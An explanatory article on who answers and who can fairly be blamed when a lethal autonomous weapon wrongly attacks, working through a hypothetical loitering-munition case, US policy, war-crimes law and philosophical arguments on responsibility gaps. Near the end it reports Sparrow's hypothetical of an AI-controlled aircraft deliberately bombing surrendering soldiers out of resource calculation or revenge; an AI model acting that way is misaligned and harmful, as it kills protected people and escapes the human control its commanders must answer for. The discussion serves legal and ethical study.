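# Accountability and responsibility for lethal autonomous weapons

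## What do accountability and responsibility mean for these weapons?

A lethal autonomous weapon can choose and attack a target by itself once a person has switched it on. Armed forces expect a named officer to answer for every attack, and they can name one for an attack by such a weapon too. But that officer may have been unable to control or foresee what the weapon did.

Accountability is the duty to answer for a result to a superior, a court or the public, and to bear the consequences. A person is responsible for a result if they can fairly be blamed or credited for it because they had enough control over it and could reasonably have foreseen it. An army can make an officer accountable by issuing an order, but it cannot make the officer responsible this way, because responsibility depends on what the officer could do and know at the time. Many writers use the two words interchangeably,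 which makes it easy to mistake proof of one for proof of the other.

### Which weapons are autonomous

A common starting point is the US Department of Defense's definition. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a policy directive usually cited as 3000.09, counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after activation, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying a particular object or group for attack, and engaging it means attacking it. The 2012 version used "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new version drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change seems to make no practical difference. The directive excludes mines, although they also go off without anyone deciding at that moment that they should.

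These definitions may change. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, another title for the Secretary of Defense, 90 days to update the directive. The department has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

The American categories differ by who or what selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon selects its own. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning that they can attack without permission but a person can stop the attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

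Academic writers more often describe a human as being in, on or out of "the loop". A human in the loop must approve each attack, a human on the loop can only intervene, and a human out of the loop has no part after launch. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published on the law and policy site Just Security, roughly matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones. The match is loose because the Pentagon counts a fire-and-forget missile as semi-autonomous. Nobody guides the missile as it homes in on its target, but a person picked that target beforehand.

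The US Defense Department's directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human ...". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the think tank CSIS, pointed out that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons or contain the phrase "human in the loop". The 2023 revision did not change either fact.

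How much control a commander has depends partly on the machine and partly on how the armed force decides to use it, so the same weapon can fall into different categories. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission alone, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. In a 2023 interview, however, the company's chief executive described operators making the final decision on each target, which puts them in the loop. By contrast, Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence described in 2025 as an autonomous munition, can reportedly find, choose and attack a target with no operator involved. This capacity is not new, since Israel's Harpy, a drone that hunts enemy radars, arguably met the American definition in the early 1990s.

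### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a higher headquarters authorises a commander to launch a group of loitering munitions, small armed drones that circle over an area until they detect a target, then dive into it and explode. They may attack air-defence vehicles anywhere within a 100-square-kilometre area for six hours, and nobody picks or approves the individual targets. One of the munitions destroys a civilian truck.

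Under the US Department of Defense's definition, these munitions are autonomous because they were sent against a type of target, "air-defence vehicles". In its glossary, the department allows a semi-autonomous weapon to attack a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but a type of target does not count as a specific group. If the commander had picked out four launchers at a known crossroads and sent the munitions against those four, the same munitions would have been semi-autonomous.

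After launch, it can become unclear whether a weapon is still attacking the target a human chose. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a particular tank formation, which scatters before the swarm arrives. If the swarm then searches the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether the original human choice still covers those attacks, or what the commander who approved the original target has to answer for if they break the law.

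The department would call the loss of the truck an "unintended engagement", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Blame for such an engagement could fall on very different people, or on no one, because the causes of failure that the department lists include coding errors, human mistakes, jamming, enemy decoys and situations that nobody anticipated.

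### Accountability: who answers, to whom, for what

Accountability in an armed force follows the chain of command, which the White House defines as the "properly designated succession of individuals" who hold authority, direction and control in pursuit of a lawful objective. Orders pass down the chain and reports pass up. The American chain runs from the president through the Secretary of Defense and the combatant commanders, who lead operations in a region or in a field such as space, down to the unit that fires, but it does not include the weapon. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) draws on work by the lawyer Rain Liivoja and colleagues to argue that every military unit, human or machine, must be under the command of a member of the armed forces. On that view, there is always a person above the munition who answers to a superior.

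A claim that somebody is accountable specifies who answers, to whom, for what, and with what consequences. In the truck example, the commander answers to the headquarters that authorised the launch, and perhaps to a military court. The truck's owner may also want an explanation and compensation, but probably has no way to demand either from the commander in person and would have to seek them from the state.

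Most of the difficulty is in deciding what the commander must answer for. It might be only personal conduct, such as whether the launch stayed within the authorised area and whether anyone checked the roads for civilian traffic, or it might be the destroyed truck itself, however careful the preparation. By military custom, commanders answer to their superiors for everything that happens under their command, whether or not they are at fault. This rule is called command accountability. A superior might ask for a written explanation, issue a reprimand or remove the commander from the post. Criminal punishment is separate and has its own conditions.

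In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls answering up the chain of command for a mistake that involved no autonomous weapon. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the commander that it was "my decision and my responsibility", so it was clear who would answer for it.

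### Responsibility: control, foresight and freedom

It is harder to say whether Ramos was responsible, in the sense of deserving blame. Devitt sets out conditions for moral responsibility that are fairly standard in philosophy: the person must be free to make the decision, know the circumstances, be capable of acting on the decision, and be reasonably able to foresee its consequences. For weapons, these conditions amount to control, foresight and freedom from coercion.

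Control means being able to make a difference to the result, though not necessarily at the moment of impact. Devitt observes that a person who plants a garden still feels responsible for the harvest six months later, and a commander who chooses the area, the hours and the target types has likewise shaped what follows. Whether the commander had enough control depends on how much influence those earlier choices gave them over the kind of result that occurred.

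Foresight covers what a careful person in the commander's position could have expected, even if the commander did not expect it. A commander who never asked whether civilians used the roads cannot plead ignorance of the trucks on them. The commander also need not have foreseen an attack on that particular truck, as long as attacks on civilian vehicles were a recognisable danger of sending those munitions to that place.

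A decision made at gunpoint is not free from coercion, and Devitt extends this to a commander whom others have given partial information to suit their own agenda. Such a commander has not decided freely enough to be morally responsible. Devitt also describes "cooked apples", sane and well-meaning soldiers whose part in a complex decision system has shrunk until they lack the freedom, awareness or ability to act that responsibility requires, even though they may still be named in the report.

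By these tests, Ramos had control, since the snipers and machine-gunners waited for authorisation, and nobody forced the decision. Whether Ramos could have foreseen the outcome is less clear. Every source agreed, which counts in Ramos's favour, but three American platoons had landed on the same ridgeline, so the danger of hitting friendly troops was known. Ramos promptly accepted accountability by telling a superior "my responsibility", though that alone could not settle whether the blame was fair.

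Responsibility is also different from causation. The driver who brought the loitering munitions to the launch site helped cause the truck's destruction, and so did the munition itself, but no one would blame the driver for making a delivery, and a munition cannot deserve blame.

Responsibility can also mean a duty, which someone can have without being to blame for anything. The "Responsibilities" section of the Pentagon directive lists the duties of various officials, one of whom must oversee standards for realistic testing. That official has this duty before any weapon has harmed anyone. It may be fair to blame the official if they neglect the duty and a munition destroys a truck as a result, but not if they do the job well and the truck is destroyed anyway.

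### How official and scholarly usage varies

Official documents seldom keep these meanings apart. One of the ethical principles for AI that the Department of Defense applies to weapons is called "Responsible". Under it, personnel must use appropriate judgment and care, and they remain "responsible" for how they develop, deploy and use AI. The department does not specify whether this means a duty, accountability or fair blame. Under a White House memorandum, commanders and heads of agencies "remain responsible and accountable" for meeting certain obligations, which concern free speech, surveillance and privacy rather than mistaken attacks. The memorandum defines neither word.

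The UK Ministry of Defence includes accountability in its definition of responsibility. *What does Responsibility mean in the context of AI development*, a discussion tool for the ministry's project teams, reproduces the definition, which requires human responsibility for systems to be clear, "ensuring accountability for their outcomes", with defined means of human control. The term therefore covers accountability, control and the assignment of tasks. The tool also advises the person in charge to accept accountability only if satisfied that they can exercise control in proportion to the risks. This sensible rule implies that someone could otherwise be made accountable without having that control.

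Devitt distinguishes moral responsibility, which has the conditions described above, from legal responsibility, which requires a human to direct the system's activities and be accountable for its behaviour. A reader who mistook the legal sense for the moral one could conclude that the commander deserves blame for the truck merely because the commander has to answer for it.

### The four combinations

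A person can be accountable for a harm, responsible for it, both, or neither. The examples in the table are invented.

| | Responsible | Not responsible |
|---|---|---|
| **Accountable** | An artillery commander shells a village after scouts report that civilians are still there. A military court tries the commander. | An officer takes over an ammunition depot at noon. An hour later a shell explodes because the previous staff stored it wrongly, and the new officer must answer to the general. |
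| **Not accountable** | An officer knowingly orders the bombing of a clinic. The government then grants a full amnesty and closes every inquiry. | A driver delivers sealed crates to an airfield, with no say in their use. A pilot later drops one of the bombs on the wrong building. |

In the clinic example, the amnesty cancels the officer's duty to answer but leaves the blame unchanged. An officer who merely hid the evidence would still owe an answer and would be evading it. The reverse is true at the depot, where the general can require the new officer to explain the bad storage even though that officer did not cause it.

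Responsibility also comes in degrees, as control and foresight do, and several people can share it. If the artillery commander's deputy had read the scouts' report and kept quiet, the deputy would deserve some blame, but that would not reduce the commander's.

The commander who launched the loitering munitions is accountable for the destruction of the truck because of their post. Whether the commander is also responsible depends on facts the case doesn't specify. If a report that morning had warned that farm trucks in the area looked like missile launchers to the munitions' sensors, and the commander launched anyway, it would be fair to blame the commander. Blame would be much harder to justify if the cause was a software fault that no test available to the commander could have revealed. Someone else might then be responsible, such as an engineer who knew of the fault or an official who approved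 the tests without proper scrutiny. If nobody was, there would be what philosophers call a responsibility gap, where a harm seems to call for blame but no person meets the conditions for it.

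## How does a commander answer for a weapon's attacks?

The commander whose munition destroyed the truck may face more than one kind of proceeding. A superior can open an inquiry without proof of wrongdoing, and the armed force can discipline the commander for carelessness. A prosecutor can also bring a war crimes charge, but must then prove the commander's state of mind. People who disagree about whether autonomous weapons leave an accountability gap are often thinking of different proceedings.

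### The duty that a commander cannot delegate

Under command accountability, commanders can delegate authority but must still answer for how others use it. Under US Navy Regulations, a commanding officer's responsibility for the command is "absolute", and delegating authority "shall in no way relieve" the officer of it. The US Army's policy on command makes commanders responsible for "everything their command does or fails to do". In both cases, "responsible" and "responsibility" refer to accountability, because the duty applies regardless of what the commander knew or could have prevented.

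A ship's captain who is asleep when the ship runs aground still answers for it. The captain trained the officers on watch and wrote their standing orders, so this rule is less harsh than it sounds. It gives commanders a reason to attend to things they cannot watch in person. It also lets an admiral demand an explanation before working out who was at fault.

The rule isn't limited to harm done by people. James Kraska, a law professor at the US Naval War College, argues that AI weapons therefore leave no accountability gap. In his view, the commander is directly and individually accountable for every means and method of warfare the force uses, including AI weapons. The commander therefore answers for choosing the weapon, for the tactics and for overseeing its use. This accountability includes the legal duty to comply with the law of armed conflict. Military and civilian superiors can enforce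 it with political, institutional and legal sanctions, including prosecution under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces.

Kraska's claim that there is always a commander to hold accountable seems right, because Kraska uses accountability in a broad sense. As *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) points out, it includes administrative and non-judicial measures as well as criminal liability. But this does not guarantee that any particular sanction will be available, and a court cannot convict someone of a war crime merely for holding a post. Whether the commander deserves blame is a separate moral question.

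These limits are easy to miss because lawyers use "command responsibility" as another name for superior responsibility, the criminal doctrine, while officers often use it to mean command accountability. According to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, a commander should exercise "command responsibility" for AI target recommendations that the commander did not produce. That is reasonable to ask of an officer, but it does not describe when a court could convict one. In *The International Law Implications of Emerging Terminology for AI in the Military Domain* (2025), the Dutch think tank HCSS urged states to scrutinise uses of the phrase that depart from its meaning in international criminal law.

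### Inquiries, discipline and loss of command

For most commanders in this position, the most likely consequences are administrative. Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, uses the term "administrative accountability" for the inquiries, sanctions and reforms with which a military or another part of government can respond to a possible violation of the law of war. Dickinson complains that the debate on autonomous weapons has concentrated on criminal trials, civil claims and state liability, and has largely overlooked this option.

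In the truck case, the headquarters might appoint an investigating officer to collect the launch order, the intelligence reports and the munition's records. The sanctions that could follow range from a reprimand to loss of command, and none requires proof of intent. In the US armed forces, a superior who has lost confidence in an officer's judgment can remove the officer for that reason alone.

Dickinson thinks administrative procedures suit autonomous weapons mainly because most crimes require intent, and in many incidents nobody may have had it. These procedures are also flexible in what they can change. If the investigating officer finds that everyone behaved carefully but that the munition's sensor confuses farm trucks with missile launchers, a criminal court could only acquit, but the army could withdraw the munition, rewrite its instructions or restrict it to areas without farms. Dickinson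 adds that standing procedures create a group of experts inside government who take the rules seriously and spread that attitude.

Autonomous weapons may make some inquiries easier. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, argues that human decisions under stress have always been hard to reconstruct, while an AI system can record the information it processed and the options it rejected. On this view, the record provides evidence for holding the commander to account and does not absolve them. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) are more cautious in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. They expect digital logs to help investigators in some cases and opaque AI to hinder them in others, and they consider the overall effect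 poorly understood. A log might show that the munition classified the truck as a launcher, but not why.

Dickinson concedes that administrative accountability depends on officials being willing to use it. The investigators belong to the same organisation as the commander, and often to the one that chose the weapon. An officer's removal also tells outsiders little about whether the officer was at fault, because a superior can remove an officer without proving fault. The officer may have launched the weapon carelessly, or a general may have wanted to show that someone was held responsible for the attack.

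### What a war-crimes prosecutor has to prove

The two most important treaties here are Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions, and the Rome Statute of 1998, which set up the International Criminal Court. The United States has ratified neither, so an American commander would be more likely to be held accountable under US military law.

Bo and colleagues list four things a prosecutor typically has to prove for a war crime of unlawful attack. A human must have carried out the conduct, it must amount to a serious violation of the law of armed conflict, the person must have had the required state of mind, and they must have taken part in a recognised way, such as by committing the crime, ordering it or assisting it. The state of mind is the hardest to prove, but problems arise before a court considers it.

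The treaties define the crimes differently. Under the Rome Statute, intentionally directing an attack at civilians or civilian objects is a crime even if nobody is hurt. Under the Protocol, the attack must kill or injure civilians, so destroying an empty truck would not be enough. The prosecutor must also show that the attack caused the casualties, which is harder when nobody can reconstruct how the weapon selected its target.

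Both treaties also criminalise attacks that the attacker knows will cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Under the Rome Statute, the harm must be "clearly" excessive. The loss of one truck in a hunt for air-defence vehicles would be unlikely to qualify.

The prosecutor might argue instead that the attack was indiscriminate, meaning roughly that nobody aimed it at a specific military target. Bo and colleagues note that neither treaty defines a separate war crime of indiscriminate attack, but the Protocol forbids treating several distinct military objectives as one. It is unclear whether this bans sending a weapon to attack separate targets without human approval, or whether the attack is lawful as long as the targets belong to one larger, identifiable objective. A six-hour search for air-defence vehicles across 100 square kilometres could be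 lawful or unlawful under this rule.

Lawyers disagree about whether failing to stop an unlawful attack is equivalent to launching one. The question would arise if the commander had a video feed and an abort button, saw the munition turn towards the truck and did nothing. Some national laws treat the two as equivalent, but the states negotiating the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule and left it out. Failing to take precautions, such as checking the roads for civilian traffic, breaches the law of armed conflict but is not in itself a war crime. A court could at most use it as evidence that the commander meant to hit civilians.

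### Intent and knowledge

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires the accused to have acted with intent and knowledge, unless another provision sets a different standard. People intend their conduct if they mean to engage in it. They intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge is awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in that way. Spadaro reports that the court's Appeals Chamber, in its 2014 judgment on the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, interpreted "will occur" as virtual certainty about future events.

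The commander's guilt would therefore depend on which of five attitudes the prosecutor could prove:

- The commander wanted the munitions to hit farm trucks. This is direct intent, and it is enough under both treaties.
- The commander wanted only to destroy launchers but was virtually certain that the munitions would attack civilian vehicles too. This is indirect intent, which is also enough.
- The commander saw a real risk to civilian vehicles and launched anyway without good reason. This is recklessness, and lawyers dispute whether it is enough.
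- The commander never considered the risk, although a careful officer would have. This is negligence, which is not enough under either treaty.
- No careful officer could have foreseen the risk. This is an accident, for which no individual is criminally liable.

Virtual certainty is a demanding standard for one munition and becomes harder to apply when a commander launches many. Suppose that each munition has a 5 per cent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, and that the errors are independent. A commander who launches one can expect it not to hit a civilian vehicle. If the commander launches a hundred, the chance of at least one such hit is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 99.4 per cent. It is not obvious how a court should treat a commander who is practically sure that some civilian vehicle will be hit over a campaign but expects each attack to hit none. The commander could reply that every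 attack was aimed at launchers, and that knowing a weapon's error rate is different from directing it at civilians.

### Is recklessness enough?

For autonomous weapons, the most important dispute concerns the commander who saw a risk and accepted it. A soldier with a rifle usually has a particular target in view, but a commander using loitering munitions decides hours beforehand, based on estimates. Unless the commander is malicious, a prosecutor can hope to prove at most that the commander knew of the risk and accepted it.

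Under the Protocol, the crime must be committed "wilfully". The official commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross takes this to include recklessness but not ordinary negligence. A person is reckless if they accept the possibility of a result without being certain of it. International tribunals have adopted the same reading for attacks on civilians, though some lawyers contest it. Article 30 of the Rome Statute does not mention recklessness, and many scholars conclude that recklessness does not meet its standard.

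The provision on attacking civilians in Article 8 uses the word "intentionally", and lawyers disagree about whether this means the same as intent and knowledge under Article 30. If it is wider, it might cover what continental lawyers call *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees that a forbidden result is likely and accepts it. Bo and colleagues conclude that a user who foresaw that an autonomous weapon's attack might be indiscriminate and went ahead anyway could be guilty under the Protocol but not under the Rome Statute. National laws also vary.

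Even if recklessness is enough, the prosecutor must show what the commander knew. Some experts want users to understand how the weapon arrives at its results, because of its complexity. Others think it is enough to know what effects it will have in the planned attack. Bo and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect everyone to know everything, and that users may assume the weapon's developers and testers acted in good faith. The weapon's manual could then become important evidence. If it warned against use near farm traffic and the commander launched there anyway, the prosecutor could use it to argue that the commander knew the risk.

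Negligence can still have legal consequences outside international criminal law. Some states make certain war crimes punishable when committed negligently, while others treat the same negligence as a disciplinary matter. In the United States, ordinary laws on negligent killing could apply to some conduct in war. But negligence may also be difficult to prove, because people tend to trust automated systems and check them too little, and a badly designed display can hide a risk from someone trying to be careful.

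In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) describes two easy cases and a hard one. A commander who orders an inappropriate use of an autonomous weapon is directly liable, and a commander who learns that somebody is about to use one for a war crime and does nothing is indirectly liable. In the hard case, the weapon's action amounts to a serious violation, but nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. Crootof proposes making the state pay rather than looking for a guilty individual.

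### Superior responsibility

Article 28 of the Rome Statute seems to offer a way around the problem of intent. Under its doctrine of superior responsibility, a court can convict military commanders of crimes that their subordinates committed. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) traces the modern doctrine to the 1945 trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom a US military commission convicted over atrocities by Japanese troops in the Philippines.

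A prosecutor has to show that the commander had effective command and control over the people who committed the crimes, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take "all necessary and reasonable measures" to prevent or repress them or to refer them for prosecution. Lawyers who worry about autonomous weapons are drawn to the words "should have known" because they cover a form of negligence, so a commander who avoided finding out about the crimes can still be liable.

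But a subordinate must have committed the crimes. If the commander ordered an operator to launch the munitions, the subordinate could be the operator or, on a bolder view, the munition itself.

Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) argue that a commander can be responsible for an autonomous cyber weapon's attacks much as for those of a subordinate soldier. A commander can withdraw or replace the weapon, direct it, and confine it to certain targets, places and times, which they think resembles the control commanders have over soldiers. They expect the commander to monitor the weapon constantly and to be able to correct it or call it off. They answer the objection that a machine cannot have a guilty mind by saying that it can still carry out the outward act, such as attacking civilians. Some superiors can already be convicted when their subordinates have an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity,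 and Buchan and Tsagourias believe the same reasoning can cover a machine.

### Why a weapon is not a subordinate

Spadaro rejects this. Commanders make decisions about withdrawal, targets and timing for every weapon in the arsenal, and that doesn't make an artillery shell a subordinate. In the 2016 trial of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, whom the Appeals Chamber later acquitted, judges at the International Criminal Court listed signs of effective control. These included the power to promote and discipline members of the force and to open investigations, which makes sense only over people. Commanders also train soldiers on the assumption that they have common sense and a basic morality, and can threaten them with punishment when training fails, but they can do neither with a munition.

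The duty to punish raises a more technical difficulty. Effective control means the material ability to prevent crimes, repress them or refer them to the authorities. A commander cannot discipline a munition or send it for trial, so treating it as a subordinate would give the commander duties that nobody could perform. Because the ability to perform these duties defines a superior, Spadaro concludes that no superior-subordinate relationship exists.

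Spadaro also answers the argument from excuses, arguing that a soldier with an excuse is an exception among people who can normally form criminal intent, while a machine never can. In Spadaro's view, superior responsibility requires a complete crime, including the state of mind. This seems the stronger reading, although some scholars dispute the interpretation it rests on.

Focusing on the human operator does not help much. If the operator honestly expected the munition to attack only launchers, the operator committed no war crime, so there is no crime for which the superior could be liable. The doctrine therefore fails in Crootof's hard case, which lawyers hoped it would solve. It works if the operator did commit a crime, for example by deliberately sending the munition against a convoy of refugees, and the commander should have known and failed to intervene.

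Spadaro still finds the doctrine useful for working out what commanders must do in advance. They should ensure that operators understand how the weapon works, how it can malfunction and how to switch it off. They should also obtain reports on its attacks and issue orders limiting where and when it operates. The first malfunction may not make anyone criminally liable, but it puts the operator and the superior on notice. If the munitions then destroy a second truck, the commander can no longer claim ignorance and may be liable for not having taken the weapon out of service until engineers corrected it.

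This is sensible, but notice may help less in court than it first appears. The superior is still liable only if a subordinate commits a crime, and one earlier malfunction makes a second possible, perhaps likely, but not virtually certain. An operator who launches again after the first truck looks reckless. A conviction over the second truck may therefore depend on the same dispute about recklessness that Article 28 seemed to avoid.

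Systems that act at machine speed may generate no information that would put a commander on notice before the harm occurs, according to *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which is mainly about military cyber operations. The paper concludes that the doctrine of command responsibility then deepens the accountability gap instead of closing it. A loitering munition that circles for hours gives a commander more time than a cyber weapon would, though perhaps not much once it starts to dive.

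### Digital subordinates and digital co-perpetrators

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want judges to adapt the existing doctrines. They write about AI systems that recommend targets for people to approve, such as those Israel has used in Gaza, not weapons that attack by themselves. But their proposals would matter even more for autonomous weapons, because the human contribution comes earlier and is harder to link to a particular attack.

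Scharf and Bazzy first propose treating such a system as a "digital subordinate". The commander's ordinary duties would apply in modified form. The duty to train soldiers would become a duty to design, test and update the system so that it complies with the law. Preventing violations would mean monitoring the system and being able to override it. Discipline would fall on the people behind the system, since punishing software is pointless. Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders, each of whom has authority over some part of the system. A court could then convict any of them on the "should have known" standard, which Scharf and Bazzy think would encourage more careful use.

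Spadaro's objections apply to this with little change. The machine still commits no crime, and anyone who moves the duty to punish on to human beings concedes that the machine is not a subordinate in the usual sense. Scharf and Bazzy themselves acknowledge that the "should have known" standard is difficult to meet when a system is opaque. If judges relaxed the standard, they would be convicting people of war crimes for failing to predict what they had little means of predicting. Spadaro thinks that extending the doctrine this way would always make whoever is nominally in control liable, which violates the principle of no punishment without fault.

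The second proposal relies on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader whom the International Criminal Court convicted in 2014 as an accessory to crimes committed in an attack on the village of Bogoro. Katanga had supplied weapons and helped coordinate the attack but had not personally carried out the crimes. Scharf and Bazzy conclude from the case that someone can be guilty for knowingly contributing to violence with foreseeable results. They would apply this principle to anyone who knowingly deploys an AI system with known or reasonably foreseeable risks, and they call the system a "digital co-perpetrator".

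Katanga's case differs in an important way. Katanga helped people who intended to commit crimes, and the court convicted him under Article 25(3)(d), which covers contributions to crimes by a group of persons "acting with a common purpose". A loitering munition has no purpose in that sense, and the operator and commander had a lawful one. An accessory must assist someone else's crime, and calling the munition a co-perpetrator does not create such a crime. The Rome Statute also forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. Lawyers could dispute whether that rule covers forms of participation, but it makes judges less likely to adapt the law boldly.

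Scharf and Bazzy also claim that accessory liability would remove the incentive to stay ignorant of how a system works. This is doubtful if guilt requires a knowing contribution, because an official who avoided reading the test results would then be safer from conviction than one who read them. The incentive disappears only if "reasonably foreseeable" risks also count, which brings the standard close to negligence. Scharf and Bazzy do not go as far as strict liability (conviction without fault), because international criminal law has traditionally treated a guilty mind as essential to serious crimes.

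### Honest mistakes by soldiers

Another response is to accept that nobody may be guilty but deny that this is a special problem, as Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, did in a 2023 article in the *Harvard National Security Journal*. A soldier commits no war crime by attacking a civilian vehicle that he genuinely believes is an enemy tank, or by firing a normally reliable missile that malfunctions and kills civilians. The law treats both as accidents. For Heller, the gap in responsibility created by autonomous weapons matters only if it is "larger than the ones that currently exist when states use only human soldiers". Heller expects the weapons to misidentify fewer targets, which should make the gap smaller.

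*The AI Ethics Principle of Responsibility and LOAC*, from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, points out that the law of armed conflict provides no remedy for lawful collateral damage and that investigations of combat incidents often cannot establish who was responsible. Insisting on a culprit whenever AI is involved would therefore set a stricter standard than the one people apply to soldiers.

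Marta Bo, the lead author of the SIPRI study, replied to Heller in 2025. Bo accepts that a gap exists for human mistakes but not that it is inevitable, and suspects that calling something a "mistake" often conceals failures in how an armed force selects its targets. Comparing human errors with those of weapons is also difficult because there are no good statistics on how often soldiers misidentify targets, and a weapon's accuracy in tests may be a poor guide to its accuracy in a new war. Many errors are not clearly human or machine errors, because engineers choose the data from which a system learns and the system's output then influences what officers decide.

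Heller's comparison answers part of the worry. A commander who had good reason to trust the loitering munitions but was wrong is in a similar position to the soldier with the faulty missile, and an acquittal would be neither new nor scandalous. In both cases a court can examine what a person believed and why.

Heller's argument is less convincing about the size of the gap, because "larger" can refer to a rate or a number. Suppose soldiers make 100 attacks and misidentify the target in 4 per cent of them, while autonomous weapons do so in 1 per cent. If the weapons are cheap and plentiful enough for 1,000 attacks, the mistakes rise from four to ten even though the rate is lower. A fault in shared software may also recur in every munition of the same type, whereas other soldiers don't usually repeat one soldier's misjudgment. Shared software is easier to correct, but only if somebody investigates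 the first error. Heller's argument concerns guilt, so it is not a reason to skip that investigation. Soldiers who make honest mistakes still have to explain them to their superiors.

### The truck case by each route

Bo knew of no prosecution for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system, so any application of these rules is a prediction. The table compares the two causes of the truck's loss considered earlier: an undetectable software fault and a warning that the commander ignored. It assumes that the commander ordered an operator to launch without passing on any warning, and that the truck's driver died.

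If the software was at fault, a superior can still remove a commander who committed no crime, because removal requires only a loss of confidence. A court needs proof that the commander was at fault, and a war-crimes conviction is uncertain even if the commander ignored a warning.

| Route | What it requires | Hidden software fault | Ignored warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command accountability | Holding the command at the time of the attack | Reaches the commander, who must explain the loss | Reaches the commander |
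| Administrative measures, such as a reprimand or loss of command | A superior's decision, usually after an inquiry; no proof of intent | Can reach the commander, even without fault | Very likely reaches the commander |
| Discipline or prosecution for negligence under national law | Carelessness of a kind that the state punishes | Does not reach a careful commander | Probably reaches the commander, depending on the state |
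| War crime under Additional Protocol I | A wilful attack that kills or injures civilians; on the Red Cross reading, recklessness is enough | Does not reach the commander | May reach the commander |
| War crime under the Rome Statute | An intentional attack on civilians or civilian objects; on the strict reading, virtual certainty of hitting them | Does not reach the commander | Probably does not, since the warning showed a risk and not a certainty |
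| Superior responsibility under Article 28 | A crime by a human subordinate that the commander knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish | Does not reach the commander, because the operator committed no crime | Does not reach the commander, for the same reason |
| "Digital subordinate", proposed by Scharf and Bazzy and not current law | Treating the AI system as the subordinate, plus what the commander should have known | Probably does not reach the commander | Would reach the commander |

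## When is it unreasonable to hold the commander responsible?

Even if a court acquitted the commander for lack of intent, the truck driver's family could still fairly blame the commander for carelessness. Moral blame requires only control and foresight, which is less than a conviction under the Rome Statute requires. But some philosophers argue that if a weapon is sufficiently autonomous, neither the commander nor anyone else meets even these conditions, so it would be unfair to blame them for what it does.

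### Machines that learn

The argument began with civilian machines. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias starts from how responsibility is usually divided between a machine's makers and its users. If a candle burns down a house during normal use, its owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias thinks that an operating manual transfers control to the operator by describing how the machine will behave, though for a candle common knowledge is enough. Sometimes nobody has enough control, as when a technician on Earth loses a Mars rover in a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. People call that an accident, and society bears the cost.

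Learning machines upset this arrangement because no manual can fully describe them. A programmer can read and correct the instructions in a conventional program, but a neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly, so its makers have to test it and watch what it does. With reinforcement learning, where a machine improves by trial and error, it may go on changing after it enters service, and some errors are then unavoidable. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had altered its own settings since installation. Matthias calls such cases a responsibility gap and sees only two options, facing the gap or giving up such machines. The second option seems unrealistic to Matthias.

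The argument applies better to a loitering munition that keeps learning between attacks, which would resemble the lift, than to one whose software stays fixed after testing. The test results still describe a munition with fixed software, although it may meet situations that the testers never gave it.

Matthias also dismisses statistics too quickly. Errors can still happen even when we know that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance, and Matthias concludes that such figures don't help decide who is responsible. But a commander who knows how often a munition errs knows the risk a launch imposes on others, and people can deserve blame for the risks they take.

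### Why nobody seems to deserve blame

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument the basis of a case against autonomous weapons. Its steps are roughly these:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could reasonably have foreseen it.
2. The programmers of a sufficiently autonomous weapon neither control nor foresee its choice of targets.
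3. The commander who sends it into battle doesn't either.
4. The weapon itself cannot deserve blame.
5. So when such a weapon kills wrongfully, there may be nobody to blame.
6. An army fights justly only if somebody can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
7. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow's example is more extreme than a mistaken attack on a truck. An aircraft controlled by an advanced AI deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The AI may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or it may want revenge for the loss of other robots.

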